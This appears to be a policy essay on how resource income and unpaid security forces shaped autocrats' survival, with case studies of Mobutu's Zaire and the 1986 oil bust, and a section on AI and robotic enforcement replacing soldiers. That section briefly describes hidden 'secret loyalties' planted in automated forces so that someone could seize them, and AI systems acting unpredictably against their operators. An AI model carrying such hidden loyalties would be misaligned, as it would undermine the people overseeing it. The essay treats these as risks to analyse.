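Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, depended largely on copper and cobalt. Mobutu Sese Seko took power in 1965 and got through one copper crash without much trouble. The price fell by more than half between spring 1974 and early 1975, and he borrowed heavily abroad. When exiled rebels invaded the copper province of Shaba in 1977 and 1978, he had help from Moroccan troops in 1977 and from French and Belgian paratroopers in 1978.

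The next loss of copper income was much worse. In the mid-1980s the state mining company, Gécamines, produced more than 450,000 tons a year. It lacked money for equipment, partly because the government had been taking its earnings, and in 1990 part of its large underground mine at Kamoto caved in. By 1993 output was below 50,000 tons, while the world price had fallen far less than output. Mobutu had helped to cause this loss, which was neither a price crash nor an export stoppage of the usual kind.

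Mobutu lost his foreign backers at the same time. The US Congress ended all military aid in November 1990 and most economic aid the next year (Human Rights Watch 1994). Duncan Guy, a reporter who was in Kinshasa during the 1991 looting, thought Mobutu could no longer pay his whole army because the Cold War had ended and Western support had gone. *Looting, Congo style* (Guy 2021) doesn't mention copper. The losses of copper income and foreign support came within about a year of each other, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

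Zaïre's government printed money to cover its budget gap. This works for a while, but inflation erodes the value of tax revenue because people pay their taxes after they earn the income. If prices double every month and a tax payment arrives two months late, it is worth a quarter of what it should have been. The state then has to print even more. Beaugrand (1997), in *Zaïre's Hyperinflation, 1990-96*, included this effect in his model of the country's inflation, which had reached four digits a year by 1993.

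Mobutu shielded part of his army from the shortage to buy its loyalty. *Zaire Army*, a profile on the military reference site GlobalSecurity, describes an army of about 25,000 in the early 1990s. The Special Presidential Division had between 7,000 and 10,000 soldiers, or between a quarter and two-fifths of the army. It had better wages, food and housing than the rest, and its pay came on time. *Zaire Army* cites press reports that Mobutu kept paying the division when civil servants and other soldiers were not being paid regularly.

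The 31st Airborne Brigade had once been in a similar position. Its soldiers earned the same basic salary as those in other units, but the money arrived regularly, and French advisers made sure that the men had food, clothing and training. The brigade fought well in Shaba in 1978 and at Moba, a town on Lake Tanganyika, in 1984. In September 1991 its unpaid soldiers led the looting of Kinshasa. Civilians joined in, at least 200 people died, and France and Belgium sent troops to evacuate about 20,000 foreigners.

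This time the French did not come to save the president. Los Angeles Times' *Riots, Anarchy in Zaire Bring Devastation* quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who said so openly. Mobutu accepted an opposition leader, Etienne Tshisekedi, as prime minister, but tried to dismiss him about a week later. The mutiny therefore won the kind of concession from a mineral-rich ruler that taxpayers are supposed to win, though the concession went to politicians rather than to the soldiers and barely lasted.

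In January 1993 the soldiers were paid in new five-million-zaire notes, each worth about $2 according to Time's *Tender into Tinder*. Tshisekedi, who still claimed to be prime minister, thought the notes would feed inflation and told shopkeepers to refuse them. The soldiers could not spend their wages, so they rioted. In 1991 they had looted alongside civilians, but this time they attacked them. Estimates of the dead range from 300 to more than 1,000.

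Many of the dead were soldiers. The presidential division put down both mutinies, reportedly executing hundreds of looters, although in 1993 its own men caused considerable damage first. A few weeks later, other troops held about 400 legislators hostage in parliament for three days. Human Rights Watch reports that soldiers demanded that parliament approve the notes as legal tender and force merchants to accept them. Mobutu had ordered the notes, but the soldiers were angry at the people who refused them.

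This helps to explain why the mutinies did not bring Mobutu down. The soldiers wanted money they could spend, and they could get some by looting, without the risk of attacking the presidential division. Guy recalls that Mobutu kept his protection unit fed and let the rank and file loot. Shopkeepers and factory owners in effect paid the army's wages for him. This could work only once, because a looted factory has nothing left to take. The civilian opposition was also too divided to take advantage of the mutinies. USIP, the peace institute funded by the US Congress, describes hundreds of opposition parties whose only common goal was to topple Mobutu.

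By late 1993, even Mobutu's presidential division had reportedly gone weeks without pay. Only his personal guards, a smaller group within the division known as the Owls, were still paid regularly. Mobutu stayed in office for more than three years after that, so the missed pay evidently did not make the division abandon him, perhaps because its members had killed so many people on his behalf that they had little to hope for from anyone else.

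In the autumn of 1996 rebels led by Laurent Kabila, with troops from Rwanda and Uganda, began the advance from eastern Zaire that ended Mobutu's rule. Rwanda's main aim was to break up the armed groups that had fled there after the genocide of 1994, an aim it would have had however much Zaire paid its soldiers. Most of Mobutu's army looted and ran. Kabila's forces took Kinshasa and the presidential palace in May 1997, and the Minnesota Daily reported that they had also captured the fortified base that protected the palace.

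Zaire would count as a case of survival in a study that looked for regime breakdown only within a year or two of the missed wages, because Kinshasa fell five years and eight months after the first mutiny. Wright and colleagues date the end of the regime to 1997 and record a new autocracy in its place. A widely used index of political change instead records a break in 1992, when Mobutu was still president, so the date his rule failed depends on the data used.

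By then, lack of pay had ruined the army as a fighting force. Maintenance crews stole and sold spare parts to make up for it, and often nearly 70 to 80 percent of the 1st Armored Brigade's tanks were out of action. American maintenance teams found that a free lunch was sometimes the only way to get the crews to work for even half the day. Mobutu had a paid division that could protect him from his unpaid soldiers by force, but it was too small to defend a country the size of Western Europe.

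It is hard to say how much of the defeat was due to pay. The best clue is the airborne brigade, which fought well in 1978 and 1984 but led the looting in 1991. By then it had lost its regular wages, but it had also lost the French support that had kept it fed and trained. Even in the brigade's good years, Mobutu had needed foreign paratroopers to hold Shaba. A fully paid army might have slowed Kabila down, and perhaps made his backers hesitate, but it might well have lost anyway.

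## How could automated enforcement remove the dependence on soldiers?

Mobutu could pay a few thousand men reliably, but they were too few to hold Zaire. If machines let a few thousand people do the work of a whole army, a ruler in his position could afford everyone he needed. Some writers expect such a ruler to need almost nobody.

### How the argument developed

Noah Smith, an economics writer, made an early version of the argument in his 2014 essay *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, which is mostly about the cost of infantry. A medieval horse archer trained all his life, while a farmer could learn to fire a gun in two weeks. Once guns spread, military success depended on motivating large numbers of ordinary people, and Smith thinks even Stalin and Mao had to win some of them over. He expects this dependence to end when autonomous drones become cheaper than infantry at any scale.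 He warns that even a country without oil would have Saudi Arabia's resource curse if its rich people got all they needed from robots.

Forethought cites a rough estimate from 2025 that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to own and run. That comes to about $158,000 for a year of nonstop work, several times what most armies pay a private. By the same estimate, mass production would cut the cost to below $1 an hour, or less than $9,000 a year.

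A ruler might want machines even if they cost as much as soldiers, because soldiers can ask for more. Heather Roff, who studies autonomous weapons, made this point in a 2016 post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. She starts from a theory that a leader survives by rewarding a "winning coalition," the people whose support keeps him in office. Autonomous weapons linked to systems that track people's movements and online activity would never threaten to leave the coalition or ask for a raise. The ruler might also use them to intimidate generals he used to pay. In the coup calculation above, cutting the officers' chance of success from 0.4 to 0.3 lowers the payment needed to keep them loyal from 10 to below zero.

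Roff also expected governments that could not develop such weapons to buy them, openly or on the black market. She thought a leader's chances of staying in power through automated violence would depend partly on access to "free resources" or foreign aid. Oil money is an obvious example of such resources.

Besides refusing orders, security forces can overthrow a government or stand aside while others do. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that a government therefore can't antagonize them too much or badly harm the part of the population they come from. Automation would weaken both restraints, even if nobody was planning a dictatorship. Governments would automate to keep up with rival states and to save money on officials in the long run. AI systems would also appeal to them because, if governments can control them, they don't take bribes or build power bases of their own.

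Forethought argues that a force need not be fully automated to be dangerous. Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. By the same reasoning, a ruler might need only a robotic palace guard strong enough to deter the rest of his army. But a small automated force would also be convenient for someone else to seize, for example through hidden instructions of the kind mentioned earlier, which Forethought calls "secret loyalties."

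All these writers rely on history when they say that dictators have needed helpers who could desert them, but the claim that machines could replace those helpers is a forecast. Forethought said in April 2025 that its scenarios required AI far more capable than any that existed then.

### Can AI income run out?

The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay, is built around Smith's comparison between robots and oil. It argues that advanced AI will resemble coal or oil more than the plow or the steam engine. AI takes immense capital to develop, a few companies and states will probably control it, and those who live on the proceeds won't need ordinary people for revenue, so they will have no financial reason to pay for schools. According to the essay, the curse is taking hold when state budgets come to look more like those of Norway, which gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, or Saudi Arabia,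 which gets 75 percent. In the average OECD country, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022.

The essay predicts that AI will be a stronger curse than oil for two reasons. Oil states still need people to staff the army and the bureaucracy, but AI and robots would replace those people. A country can also run out of oil but not of AI, so a state living on AI would have less reason to diversify than Saudi Arabia has today. Fear of revolt led Oman to build clinics, but the essay argues that rulers would probably lose that fear if they had cheap autonomous drones and surveillance good enough to spot nearly every threat.

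AI has no reserves to deplete. Countries whose oil was running out tended to become more democratic, and an income that never declined would close off that route to democracy. But the price of AI can fall, and income with it. Oil exporters lost money in 1986 and 2014 because the price fell, even though they had plenty of oil left.

*unit economics vs the singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains how AI could transform the economy without giving any state much revenue. Developers can "distill" a leading model by training a cheaper one to imitate it. If the copies perform about as well, competition will push prices down toward the cost of computing. Suppose a job uses $10 of computing and sells for $100. If competitors drive the price down to $12, the seller's margin falls from $90 to $2, although the customer gets the same work.

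In *Up the Stack*, Kapur argues that AI companies will probably escape this trap by selling products that customers find hard to leave. They have a strong motive to try, since they and their suppliers must recover the $4–8 trillion that forecasters expect them to invest by the early 2030s. Nobody yet knows whether AI will earn lasting profits comparable to oil rent.

AI income also takes more upkeep. Oil left in the ground this year is still there next year, whereas an idle chip loses value. The State of AI's *Enterprise Strategy*, from a trade publication, reports that four large American cloud companies recorded about $149 billion of depreciation in the year to March 2026. Not all of that was on AI equipment, but it gives an idea of how much such businesses must spend to maintain their capacity. Mines and wells also decay without investment, as happened at Gécamines in Zaire, so the difference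 is one of degree.

Location matters more for the rulers discussed here. Oil lies under a ruler's territory, but AI profits can go elsewhere. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) predicts that they will move easily across borders and warns against equating them with petroleum rents. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, notes that AI companies can transfer their intangible property to affiliates in low-tax countries. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

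*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country in which a foreign company runs the AI, charges a tax-deductible license fee and books the profit abroad. If the government did nothing, 13.1 percent of the country's output went abroad untaxed, though the exact figure depends on the model's assumptions. A tax on robots was easy to collect but missed this money, because the lasting profits came from the AI, not the machines. Most oil states would be in the same position. The United Arab Emirates may be a partial exception, since it has its own AI developer, G42. Other oil rulers would have to buy automated enforcement with their oil money, and it would bring in no income to replace that money when the oil price fell.

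### What machines do in late 2026

Soldiers and police watch people for a ruler, identify the ones he worries about, decide what to do with them, use force, guard places and maintain their own equipment. *Blood and robots* (Gartzke, 2019) describes how armies have long tried to replace people with machines in battle, and how the need for human judgment on the spot limited how far they could do so. That limit has since eased much more for some jobs than for others.

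Machines already do most of the surveillance. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) reports that AI-equipped cameras in African states cluster where opposition parties organize, not where ordinary crime is highest. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six AI systems in six countries, reports that one company's license plate cameras operate in more than 6,000 US cities. People still choose where the cameras go and whom to look for.

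Identification is nearly as advanced. Thirteen British police forces use vans that match the faces of passersby in real time. In Moscow, the metro introduced a face recognition system called Sfera as a convenient way to pay fares. Police then used it to find protesters, though officers still had to make the arrests. By 2022 they had detained 141 people whom the system had identified. Some past demonstrators reported that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no protest was under way.

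Identifying protesters early makes the officers' job easier to carry out. An officer sent by a camera system to confront one person at home on the eve of a protest is probably much less likely to refuse than the Iranian conscripts who faced whole crowds in 1979. Global Voices adds that the cameras can work without any arrests, because people who know they can be identified may decide not to organize. A ruler could therefore become less dependent on his soldiers' willingness to shoot long before he had machines that could shoot in their place. How much less is hard to measure, because there is no record of protests that were deterred.

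A government that doesn't mind detaining the wrong people can automate the choice of whom to detain with quite simple systems. China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform gathers medical, location, electricity and phone data on the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang. Its cameras use advanced computer vision, but Sania and colleagues cite investigations showing that the platform used basic fixed rules, not machine learning, to determine whom to detain.

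In Gaza, the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to recommend people as targets, with an error rate of about 10 percent. It has reportedly stopped using Lavender, though this is unconfirmed. The military said that analysts verified each recommendation, but investigative reports found that they spent about 20 seconds on each one, just long enough to check that the target was male. The analysts could in principle have refused, but they had little time to find a reason to. Officials can thus lose their discretion while the ruler still has to employ and pay them.

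Police robots are much less able to use force. Hangzhou, in eastern China, put 15 humanoid robots on traffic duty in May 2026, according to Popa's *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (2026). They can spot an e-bike rider without a helmet and issue a polite warning. But Reuters' *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) describes a machine on wheels with no gun and no power to arrest anyone. In People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026), a human officer directs traffic on the other side of the same intersection.

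The use of machines has gone much further in war. Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. These missions included supply runs, evacuations and combat. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an attack in which Russian drones stopped the robots.

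AI has also begun to drive military ground robots. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reports on a mission by Ukraine's Achilles brigade. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes another Ukrainian robot that covered almost 20 kilometers with nobody steering. Its crew had used a laser scan to map the route in 3D beforehand, and they kept watch for mines and Russian drones.

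These battles are a poor guide to how robots would control a city. Demonstrators have no attack drones, so 28 armed robots that failed against the Russian army could still kill a great many of them. But a ruler usually wants to detain his leading opponents and get everyone else back to work. That requires searching apartments, picking one person out of a group and taking him away alive, which none of these machines does.

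Guarding suits machines better, because they can stay in one place. *'Not 300 but almost'* (Amir, 2026) reports that an armed Ukrainian robot held a front-line position for 45 days, with people running it remotely, two days at a time. Ukraine uses such machines partly because it is short of infantry, as the title *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) suggests.

Civilian guard robots have easier work. Humanoid robots patrolled the Hangzhou Marathon on November 1 and gave traffic warnings, which their manufacturer presented as a way to reduce officers' workload (Zhang, 2026, *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*). Singapore hopes to have robots that help to run prisons by 2028, according to CNN Indonesia's *Singapura Bakal Punya Polisi Robot Humanoid AI 2028 Nanti* (2026).

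People still do almost all of the maintenance. Even the robot that held its position for 45 days needed people to charge, reload and repair it. If these workers go unpaid, they may sell the spare parts, as Zaire's maintenance crews did.

The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the argument, in which machines replace many of the people who watch and identify suspects, and let the remaining police and soldiers do more. The claim that a force could operate without any people still depends on forecasts that machines will be able to make arrests, run prisons and carry out repairs. Those forecasts may come true quickly, given how much drones have improved since Smith's essay.

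### Fewer people with more power

The main objection is that a ruler with a robot army would still depend on people, though different ones. Layton, in *Our New Model Robot Armies*, an essay from the late 2010s, quotes a forecast that a battlegroup of 1,200 soldiers might shrink to 250 or 300 by 2030, with several thousand robots. But he expects such an army to become "very tail heavy," with many skilled technicians behind the front. These technicians take years to train, so the ruler couldn't quickly replace any who left. The ruler would also need operators for whatever the machines couldn't do alone, and foreign companies to supply chips and software.

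A reader makes a good reply in a comment under Roff's post. Riot-control robots might need a lot of human supervision, but the operators could be fewer than the police they replaced. The operators would work unarmed in a few buildings, where a handful of armed loyalists could guard them all. Digital records would show what each operator had done.

Operators and technicians would also be cheaper in total than the soldiers they replace, even on high salaries. Suppose a ruler replaces 20,000 soldiers who earn $5,000 a year with 500 operators and technicians who earn $100,000. His wage bill falls from $100 million to $50 million, not counting the cost of the machines, and in a bad year he has to keep paying 500 people instead of 20,000. He would also save on supplies, since robots "don't need food, they don't need water", according to a Ukrainian quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer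 robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*.

High salaries may not be enough to keep a robot army's technicians, because they can often find work abroad. They would have the same bargaining power as the foreign workers who made Saudi Arabia drop its income tax in 1988, unless the ruler took away their passports.

A technician with access to the control software could do far more damage than a soldier who refuses an order. The soldier's refusal takes one rifle out of action, but the technician might ground a whole fleet or turn it against the ruler. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a recent forum post, suggests that mass protests may become easy to ignore while individual hackers and saboteurs can still disrupt large systems.

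A small staff makes sabotage less likely but a strike easier to organize, so whether it is safer for the ruler depends on which he fears more. If 20 technicians can all do one another's jobs, a strike works only if nearly all join. But any one of them can sabotage the system. If each has a 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent.

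The ruler can reduce the second risk by having the technicians work in ten fixed pairs, with both members needed to approve any change. The yearly risk falls to about 0.1 percent if their decisions are independent, but they probably aren't. Technicians who share an office also share grievances, and if the ruler runs short of money and misses a payday, all 20 go unpaid at once, so the safeguard would be weakest then.

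The machines themselves might be unreliable. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because a machine can only simulate loyalty and may eventually act against the regime. The point about simulation seems weak, since a ruler needs only obedience from his robots. The risk of unpredictable behavior is more serious, and the claim about obedient AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* is conditional on someone being able to control it. Both papers' claims are still forecasts.

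Foreign suppliers are harder for a ruler to guard than technicians, because he cannot post armed loyalists at a chip factory in another country. The Insider, an investigative news outlet, reports that authoritarian governments critically need powerful chips and get them through legal exceptions to import restrictions, gray-market supply chains or investment in their own factories. Face recognition software from the Russian company NtechLab has turned up in Iran, so even a heavily sanctioned state has found a seller. A ruler with several possible suppliers may pay more and wait longer, but no single supplier can easily deprive him of automated enforcement.

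These companies are also unlikely to ask for elections or cheaper bread, as the families of his own soldiers might. They want payment, usually in foreign currency, which an oil ruler earns mainly by selling oil.

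## What did the 1986 price collapse do to oil-dependent regimes?

The price of oil roughly halved in 1986, and oil rulers all ran short of foreign currency at once. The price stayed low until Iraq invaded Kuwait four years later. Few of these rulers fell in those years, though many should have if rent keeps autocrats in power. It is less clear whether the lost rent did them little harm or whether the harm took longer to appear than most studies allow for.

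### Smith's count

Benjamin Smith, who later wrote *Rethinking the Resource Curse* with Waldner, published the best-known statistical study of the question in 2004. *Oil Wealth and Regime Survival in the Developing World, 1960–1999* covers 107 developing countries, 19 of which depended heavily on oil exports. Smith measured dependence as the value of oil exports divided by GDP. He tracked political change with Polity, an index that scores each country yearly from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy), and counted a regime as having failed when its score changed by 3 points or more.

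Smith found that countries that depended more on oil had fewer regime failures, fewer civil wars and less protest against the state. He then tested whether the boom of the 1970s or the bust that began in 1986 had changed this for the 19 big exporters. Protest increased after 1986 but seldom brought down a regime, and he found no statistically significant rise in regime failure.

Smith also tested whether oil regimes lasted longer because they were more repressive. If so, controlling for repression should have shrunk the estimated effect of oil, as Ross expected controlling for taxes to do in his test, but it didn't. According to Hlavac's (2010) *Comment on Benjamin Smith (2004)*, Smith concluded that something other than spending on coercion must explain why these regimes lasted.

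Smith's study doesn't show whether the rulers who survived the crash did so by continuing to pay their soldiers. According to Hlavac, Smith controlled for how authoritarian each government was, but two equally authoritarian governments can differ greatly in how well they pay their police.

### How long did oil's protection last?

When a study finds "no significant effect," the effect may be small, or the data may be too thin to measure it. Smith's results look more like the second case. He estimated two models of the bust, and in one of them oil's effect on the risk of regime failure depends on how long the slump has lasted:

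effect = oil exports as a share of GDP × (−6.606 + 0.577t)

Here t is 0 before the crash, 1 in 1986, 2 in 1987 and so on. A negative result means that oil makes failure less likely. The −6.606 is oil's protective effect before the crash, and the 0.577 is how much that effect shrinks each year afterward. The last two columns below apply the formula to countries whose oil exports equal 40 percent and 20 percent of GDP, respectively.

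| Year | t | −6.606 + 0.577t | Effect at 40% of GDP | Effect at 20% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | 0 | −6.61 | −2.64 | −1.32 |
| 1986 | 1 | −6.03 | −2.41 | −1.21 |
| 1990 | 5 | −3.72 | −1.49 | −0.74 |
| 1996 | 11 | −0.26 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 1997 | 12 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Oil's estimated protective effect reaches zero when 0.577t equals 6.606, after a little over 11 years. On this estimate, oil still slightly reduced the risk of regime failure in 1996 but increased it from 1997. Eleven years is a long time for a ruler to survive, but the estimate does not show that the bust made no difference.

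The crash can also reduce protection by lowering oil's share of GDP. A country whose share falls from 40 to 20 percent in 1986 sees its estimated protection go from −2.64 to −1.21, a loss of more than half. If the share had stayed at 40 percent, the loss would have been less than a tenth. Smith's test of the bust covers only the gradual loss, and the sudden loss is part of the ordinary oil effect. The sudden loss may not be real, because the estimate assumes that a country that loses half its oil income becomes like one that never had that income. Disputes over Ross's work have shown how risky that assumption is.

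The 0.577 estimate is also very imprecise. Its standard error is 0.328, so it is significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent, and the corresponding estimate in the other model is not significant even at 10 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 1.22. At the upper end, oil regimes would have lost their protection by 1991, about five years after the bust. The interval also includes zero, so Smith's data are compatible with the bust having had no effect on them.

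There were too few regime failures to estimate the effect much more precisely. Nineteen exporters over the 14 years from 1986 to 1999 give at most 266 yearly observations. If regimes had failed at 4.6 percent a year, the average rate for autocracies in Wright and colleagues' data, there would have been about 12 failures. A rise of a third would have meant about four more, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

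### What the count misses

Smith's analysis omits Angola, Iraq and Qatar. All three regimes outlasted the crash by at least several years, so including them would probably have strengthened his finding that the bust ended few regimes. But leaving out Angola and Iraq makes oil states look more peaceful than they were, because Angola was in civil war for most of the period and Iraq faced large uprisings in 1991.

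The rule for counting failures is a bigger problem, because it can miss a ruler's fall and record a failure where the ruler survived. In August 1985 General Ibrahim Babangida overthrew General Muhammadu Buhari in Nigeria, but the country's score probably changed little because one military ruler replaced another. In Gabon, President Omar Bongo allowed rival parties in 1990, which probably counts as a regime failure, but he stayed in office until he died in 2009.

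Wright and colleagues found that oil income protects regimes mainly against rival autocrats. If they are right, a loss of oil income should mostly lead to one dictatorship replacing another, the kind of change a three-point rule is most likely to miss. Smith's study might therefore have found little effect even if the crash had brought down several regimes.

Hlavac worries instead that instability may cause oil dependence. Investors avoid an unstable country, so it develops few other industries and oil makes up more of its economy. This could well be true, but it would make oil-dependent countries look less stable than oil alone would make them. Smith found that they were more stable, so correcting for this effect might strengthen his result.

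### Which exporters got into trouble

Vlaskamp's *Pathways to instability* took a broader approach, counting riots and failed coups as well as changes of regime. He assessed 29 oil producers one by one, asking whether each had become less stable during the 1980s and whether falling oil prices had contributed. He found that both were true of eleven: Algeria, Cameroon, Congo-Brazzaville, Ecuador, Gabon, Mexico, Nigeria, the Soviet Union, Trinidad and Tobago, Tunisia and Venezuela.

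Vlaskamp classed 18 countries as dependent on oil but having little of it per person, meaning that their oil income was generally below $2,000 a head and their oil exports were worth more than 10 percent of GDP. Cheap oil made 11 of these countries less stable, but it did not destabilize any of the 11 countries outside the group. Libya was outside the group. Its annual oil revenue fell from $21 billion in 1981 to $5.4 billion in 1986, yet Muammar Gaddafi ruled for another 25 years. He did have to limit his ambitions abroad, including his war in Chad, which ended in a ceasefire in 1987.

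Vlaskamp also argues that each unstable country had one of three political features: heavy use of patronage, relatively generous public services or a high degree of political freedom. The evidence for this is weaker. He set the cutoff for patronage at a gap in the data, noting that four of the five countries above it had been unstable, so the link between patronage and instability partly results from his choice of cutoff. One of his tables also lists Algeria, one of the clearest cases of instability, with the countries that stayed calm. The pattern in oil income per head is simpler and harder to dismiss, but it also depends on his judgment of which troubles were due to oil.

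His count conflicts with Smith's less than it first appears to. Eight of the eleven unstable countries were not democracies when the price collapsed. By the end of 1992, the ruling group had clearly lost power in only two of those eight, the Soviet Union and Congo-Brazzaville. Cheap oil seems to have caused a lot of instability but rarely removed the ruling group.

### Saudi Arabia and Algeria

Saudi oil revenue fell from $102 billion in 1980 to $28.5 billion in 1986, by Vlaskamp's figures, though most of that loss came before the price collapsed. The government delayed building projects and drew on its savings. It withdrew its 1988 tax on foreign workers and avoided cuts that most citizens would notice. There is no sign that its soldiers or police went unpaid.

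The kingdom even paid Britain for Tornado fighter jets in crude oil instead of cash, under a 1986 agreement. No serious challenge to the monarchy followed. The Saudi case mainly shows that a very rich ruler can wait out a price collapse, and it is little help in predicting what happens to rulers who can't.

Algeria's export income, nearly all from oil and gas, fell by around 40 percent in 1986. The ruling party, the National Liberation Front, had used that income to provide a large population with free schooling, free health care and many state jobs. When the income fell, it cut imports and laid people off while a large young generation was looking for work.

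In October 1988 riots began in Algiers and spread to other cities. President Chadli Bendjedid called in the army, which fired on the crowds. The official death toll was 159, and other estimates reach about 500.

In October 1988 Algerian soldiers fired on crowds, which the shah's conscripts had refused to do nine years earlier. Bendjedid already had the obedience a robot army would have given him, but it wasn't enough. The shooting cleared the streets but brought in no money. Within five months Algeria had a new constitution that allowed rival parties, because the leadership hoped to win a free election and share the blame for further cuts.

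The election plan failed because an Islamist party, the Islamic Salvation Front, won the local elections of 1990 and took a large lead in the first round of the national vote in December 1991. In January 1992 the army forced Bendjedid to resign and canceled the second round. The civil war that followed killed perhaps 150,000 people. The generals kept the regime's core in power but removed the president who had depended on them. Automated enforcement is supposed to eliminate that danger for rulers.

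Algeria's army received its pay throughout the war, but oil and gas income did not also cover the country's debts. In 1994, when Algeria could no longer keep up its payments, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lent it money and foreign governments let it delay repaying them. Without this help, the generals might have had to choose between paying the country's creditors and paying their soldiers.

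### Nigeria, Gabon and Congo

Nigeria's oil income fell from about $25 billion in 1980 to less than $7 billion in 1986. Officers overthrew an elected government at the end of 1983 and its military successor, Buhari, in 1985. Both coups came before the worst of the price fall. Vlaskamp calls the first coup unrelated to oil when he explains how he classified countries, but in his account of Nigeria he traces it to a fight over shrinking oil money that made officials more corrupt and gave the army its pretext.

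Babangida ruled from 1985 to 1993, so he had to govern through the crash itself. In 1986 he let Nigeria's currency, the naira, lose most of its value, so that each dollar of oil income brought in more naira for wages. But prices then rose by around 50 percent in both 1988 and 1989, and a soldier on a fixed wage would have lost more than half his purchasing power. Babangida treated officers better, giving them government posts and, reportedly, thousands of new cars.

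Nigerian crowds rioted against Ibrahim Babangida's austerity program in 1989. In April 1990 junior officers attacked his residence in Lagos and seized the radio station, but loyal troops defeated them the same day. In their broadcast, the officers complained more about northern domination of the country than about pay.

Babangida resigned in 1993 after he canceled the result of a presidential election, and General Sani Abacha seized power a few months later. The army stayed in power until 1999. Throughout, the main danger to each ruler came from fellow officers, and oil income mattered largely as the prize they competed for.

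Gabon and Congo-Brazzaville could not devalue their currency as Babangida did the naira, because they used the CFA franc, which was fixed to the French franc. The French franc was also rising against the dollar. A barrel of oil sold for $26 in 1985, or about 11,700 CFA francs, and for $13 the next year, or about 4,500. The dollar price fell by half, but the amount available for local wages fell by 61 percent.

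Congo's government, already deep in debt, signed an agreement with the World Bank that required it to halve its budget. When it proposed lower civil service salaries and student stipends, people went on strike. In 1991 President Denis Sassou-Nguesso promised pay rises he had no money for, but later that year a national conference of politicians, unions and churches took away most of his powers.

The army's commander kept his troops out of the dispute, so Sassou-Nguesso lost power without a fight. Soldiers caused trouble only afterward, in January 1992, when they occupied key points in the capital and demanded unpaid wages, the return of dismissed colleagues and the removal of a defense official. By then a transitional government was in charge and had inherited the wage bill. Sassou-Nguesso came third in that year's presidential election. He took the country back by force in 1997, with help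 from Angolan troops. Vlaskamp notes that his old network of allies and clients had never really passed to his successor.

Gabon had nearly used up its financial reserves by 1987. Bongo survived several plots in the late 1980s and serious riots in 1990. During the riots, France sent troops to the oil city of Port-Gentil, officially to protect French citizens. Bongo then held a multiparty election, and his party kept its majority.

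His country had roughly three times as much oil per person as Congo, so he had more money to hand out even at the lower price. He also had a foreign protector with its own oil interests, while Sassou-Nguesso was losing his Soviet sponsors. It is hard to say which mattered more.

Meierding (2018), in *For lessons on the effects of cheap oil, look to sub-Saharan Africa*, describes two dangers for small producers like these. Powerful people who get less oil money may stop supporting the ruler, and if he also cuts spending on his security forces, he may be unable to stop them. Congo fits the first half of her argument well, since many of the people who turned on Sassou-Nguesso had lived off the state. The second half is harder to confirm because his army never tried to save him.

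### Police who mutinied and soldiers who regretted

Even the countries that Vlaskamp counts as stable, such as Egypt, had some close calls. Egypt's oil sales fell from $2.9 billion in 1983 to $1.36 billion in 1987, but American aid helped the government through. In February 1986, as oil prices were collapsing, about 20,000 riot police conscripts mutinied and burned hotels near the pyramids. They earned only a few dollars a month and had heard a rumor that the government would make them serve a fourth year. The regular army, whose soldiers lived much better, crushed the mutiny, and more than a hundred people died.

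There is no good evidence that lost oil revenue caused the mutiny, since Egypt had paid its conscripts badly for years. But the mutiny shows why it is not enough to ask whether a ruler paid his troops. President Hosni Mubarak survived because, like Mobutu in Zaire, he had a second force that he treated better than the first.

In Venezuela, using soldiers against rioters harmed the government only later. When the government raised fuel prices and bus fares in February 1989, riots broke out in Caracas, and troops obeyed orders to suppress them, killing hundreds of people. Three years later, officers led by Lieutenant Colonel Hugo Chávez tried to seize power, and Chávez afterward said that the killings had spurred his movement on. Advocates of automation have a stronger case here than in Algeria, because machines would not have resented the president who ordered the shooting. But Chávez's group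 had been plotting since the early 1980s and might have acted anyway.

### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union, the world's biggest oil producer, was the largest state to fall after the crash. In *The Soviet Collapse*, Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's government for part of 1992, traced its end to September 13, 1985, when the Saudi oil minister announced that the kingdom would stop defending the price. Gaidar put the Soviet loss at about $20 billion a year, in a country that relied on oil exports to pay for imported grain. Its leaders could have charged their Eastern European allies hard currency for oil, cut food imports or cut the arms industry, but they found each too dangerous and borrowed instead. When they sought a large loan from 300 banks in 1989, only five were willing to take part. That left Western governments, and Gaidar argues that Moscow couldn't use force in Poland or the Baltic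 republics without losing the $100 billion it hoped to get from them. A reviewer of his book on the subject in City Journal objected that he gave economic forces all the credit for the collapse and treated dissidents such as Andrei Sakharov as minor actors. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had also weakened the party's control, and his reluctance to shed blood probably wasn't only about loans. In *Collapse of an Empire*, Gaidar (2007) called the Soviet system unstable by nature, with only the time and manner of its collapse in question, so even on his account the oil price affected when it fell more than whether it would. If he is right about the loans, automated enforcement would not have helped, because the lenders objected to the violence, whether people or machines carried it out.

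### Why so few regimes ended

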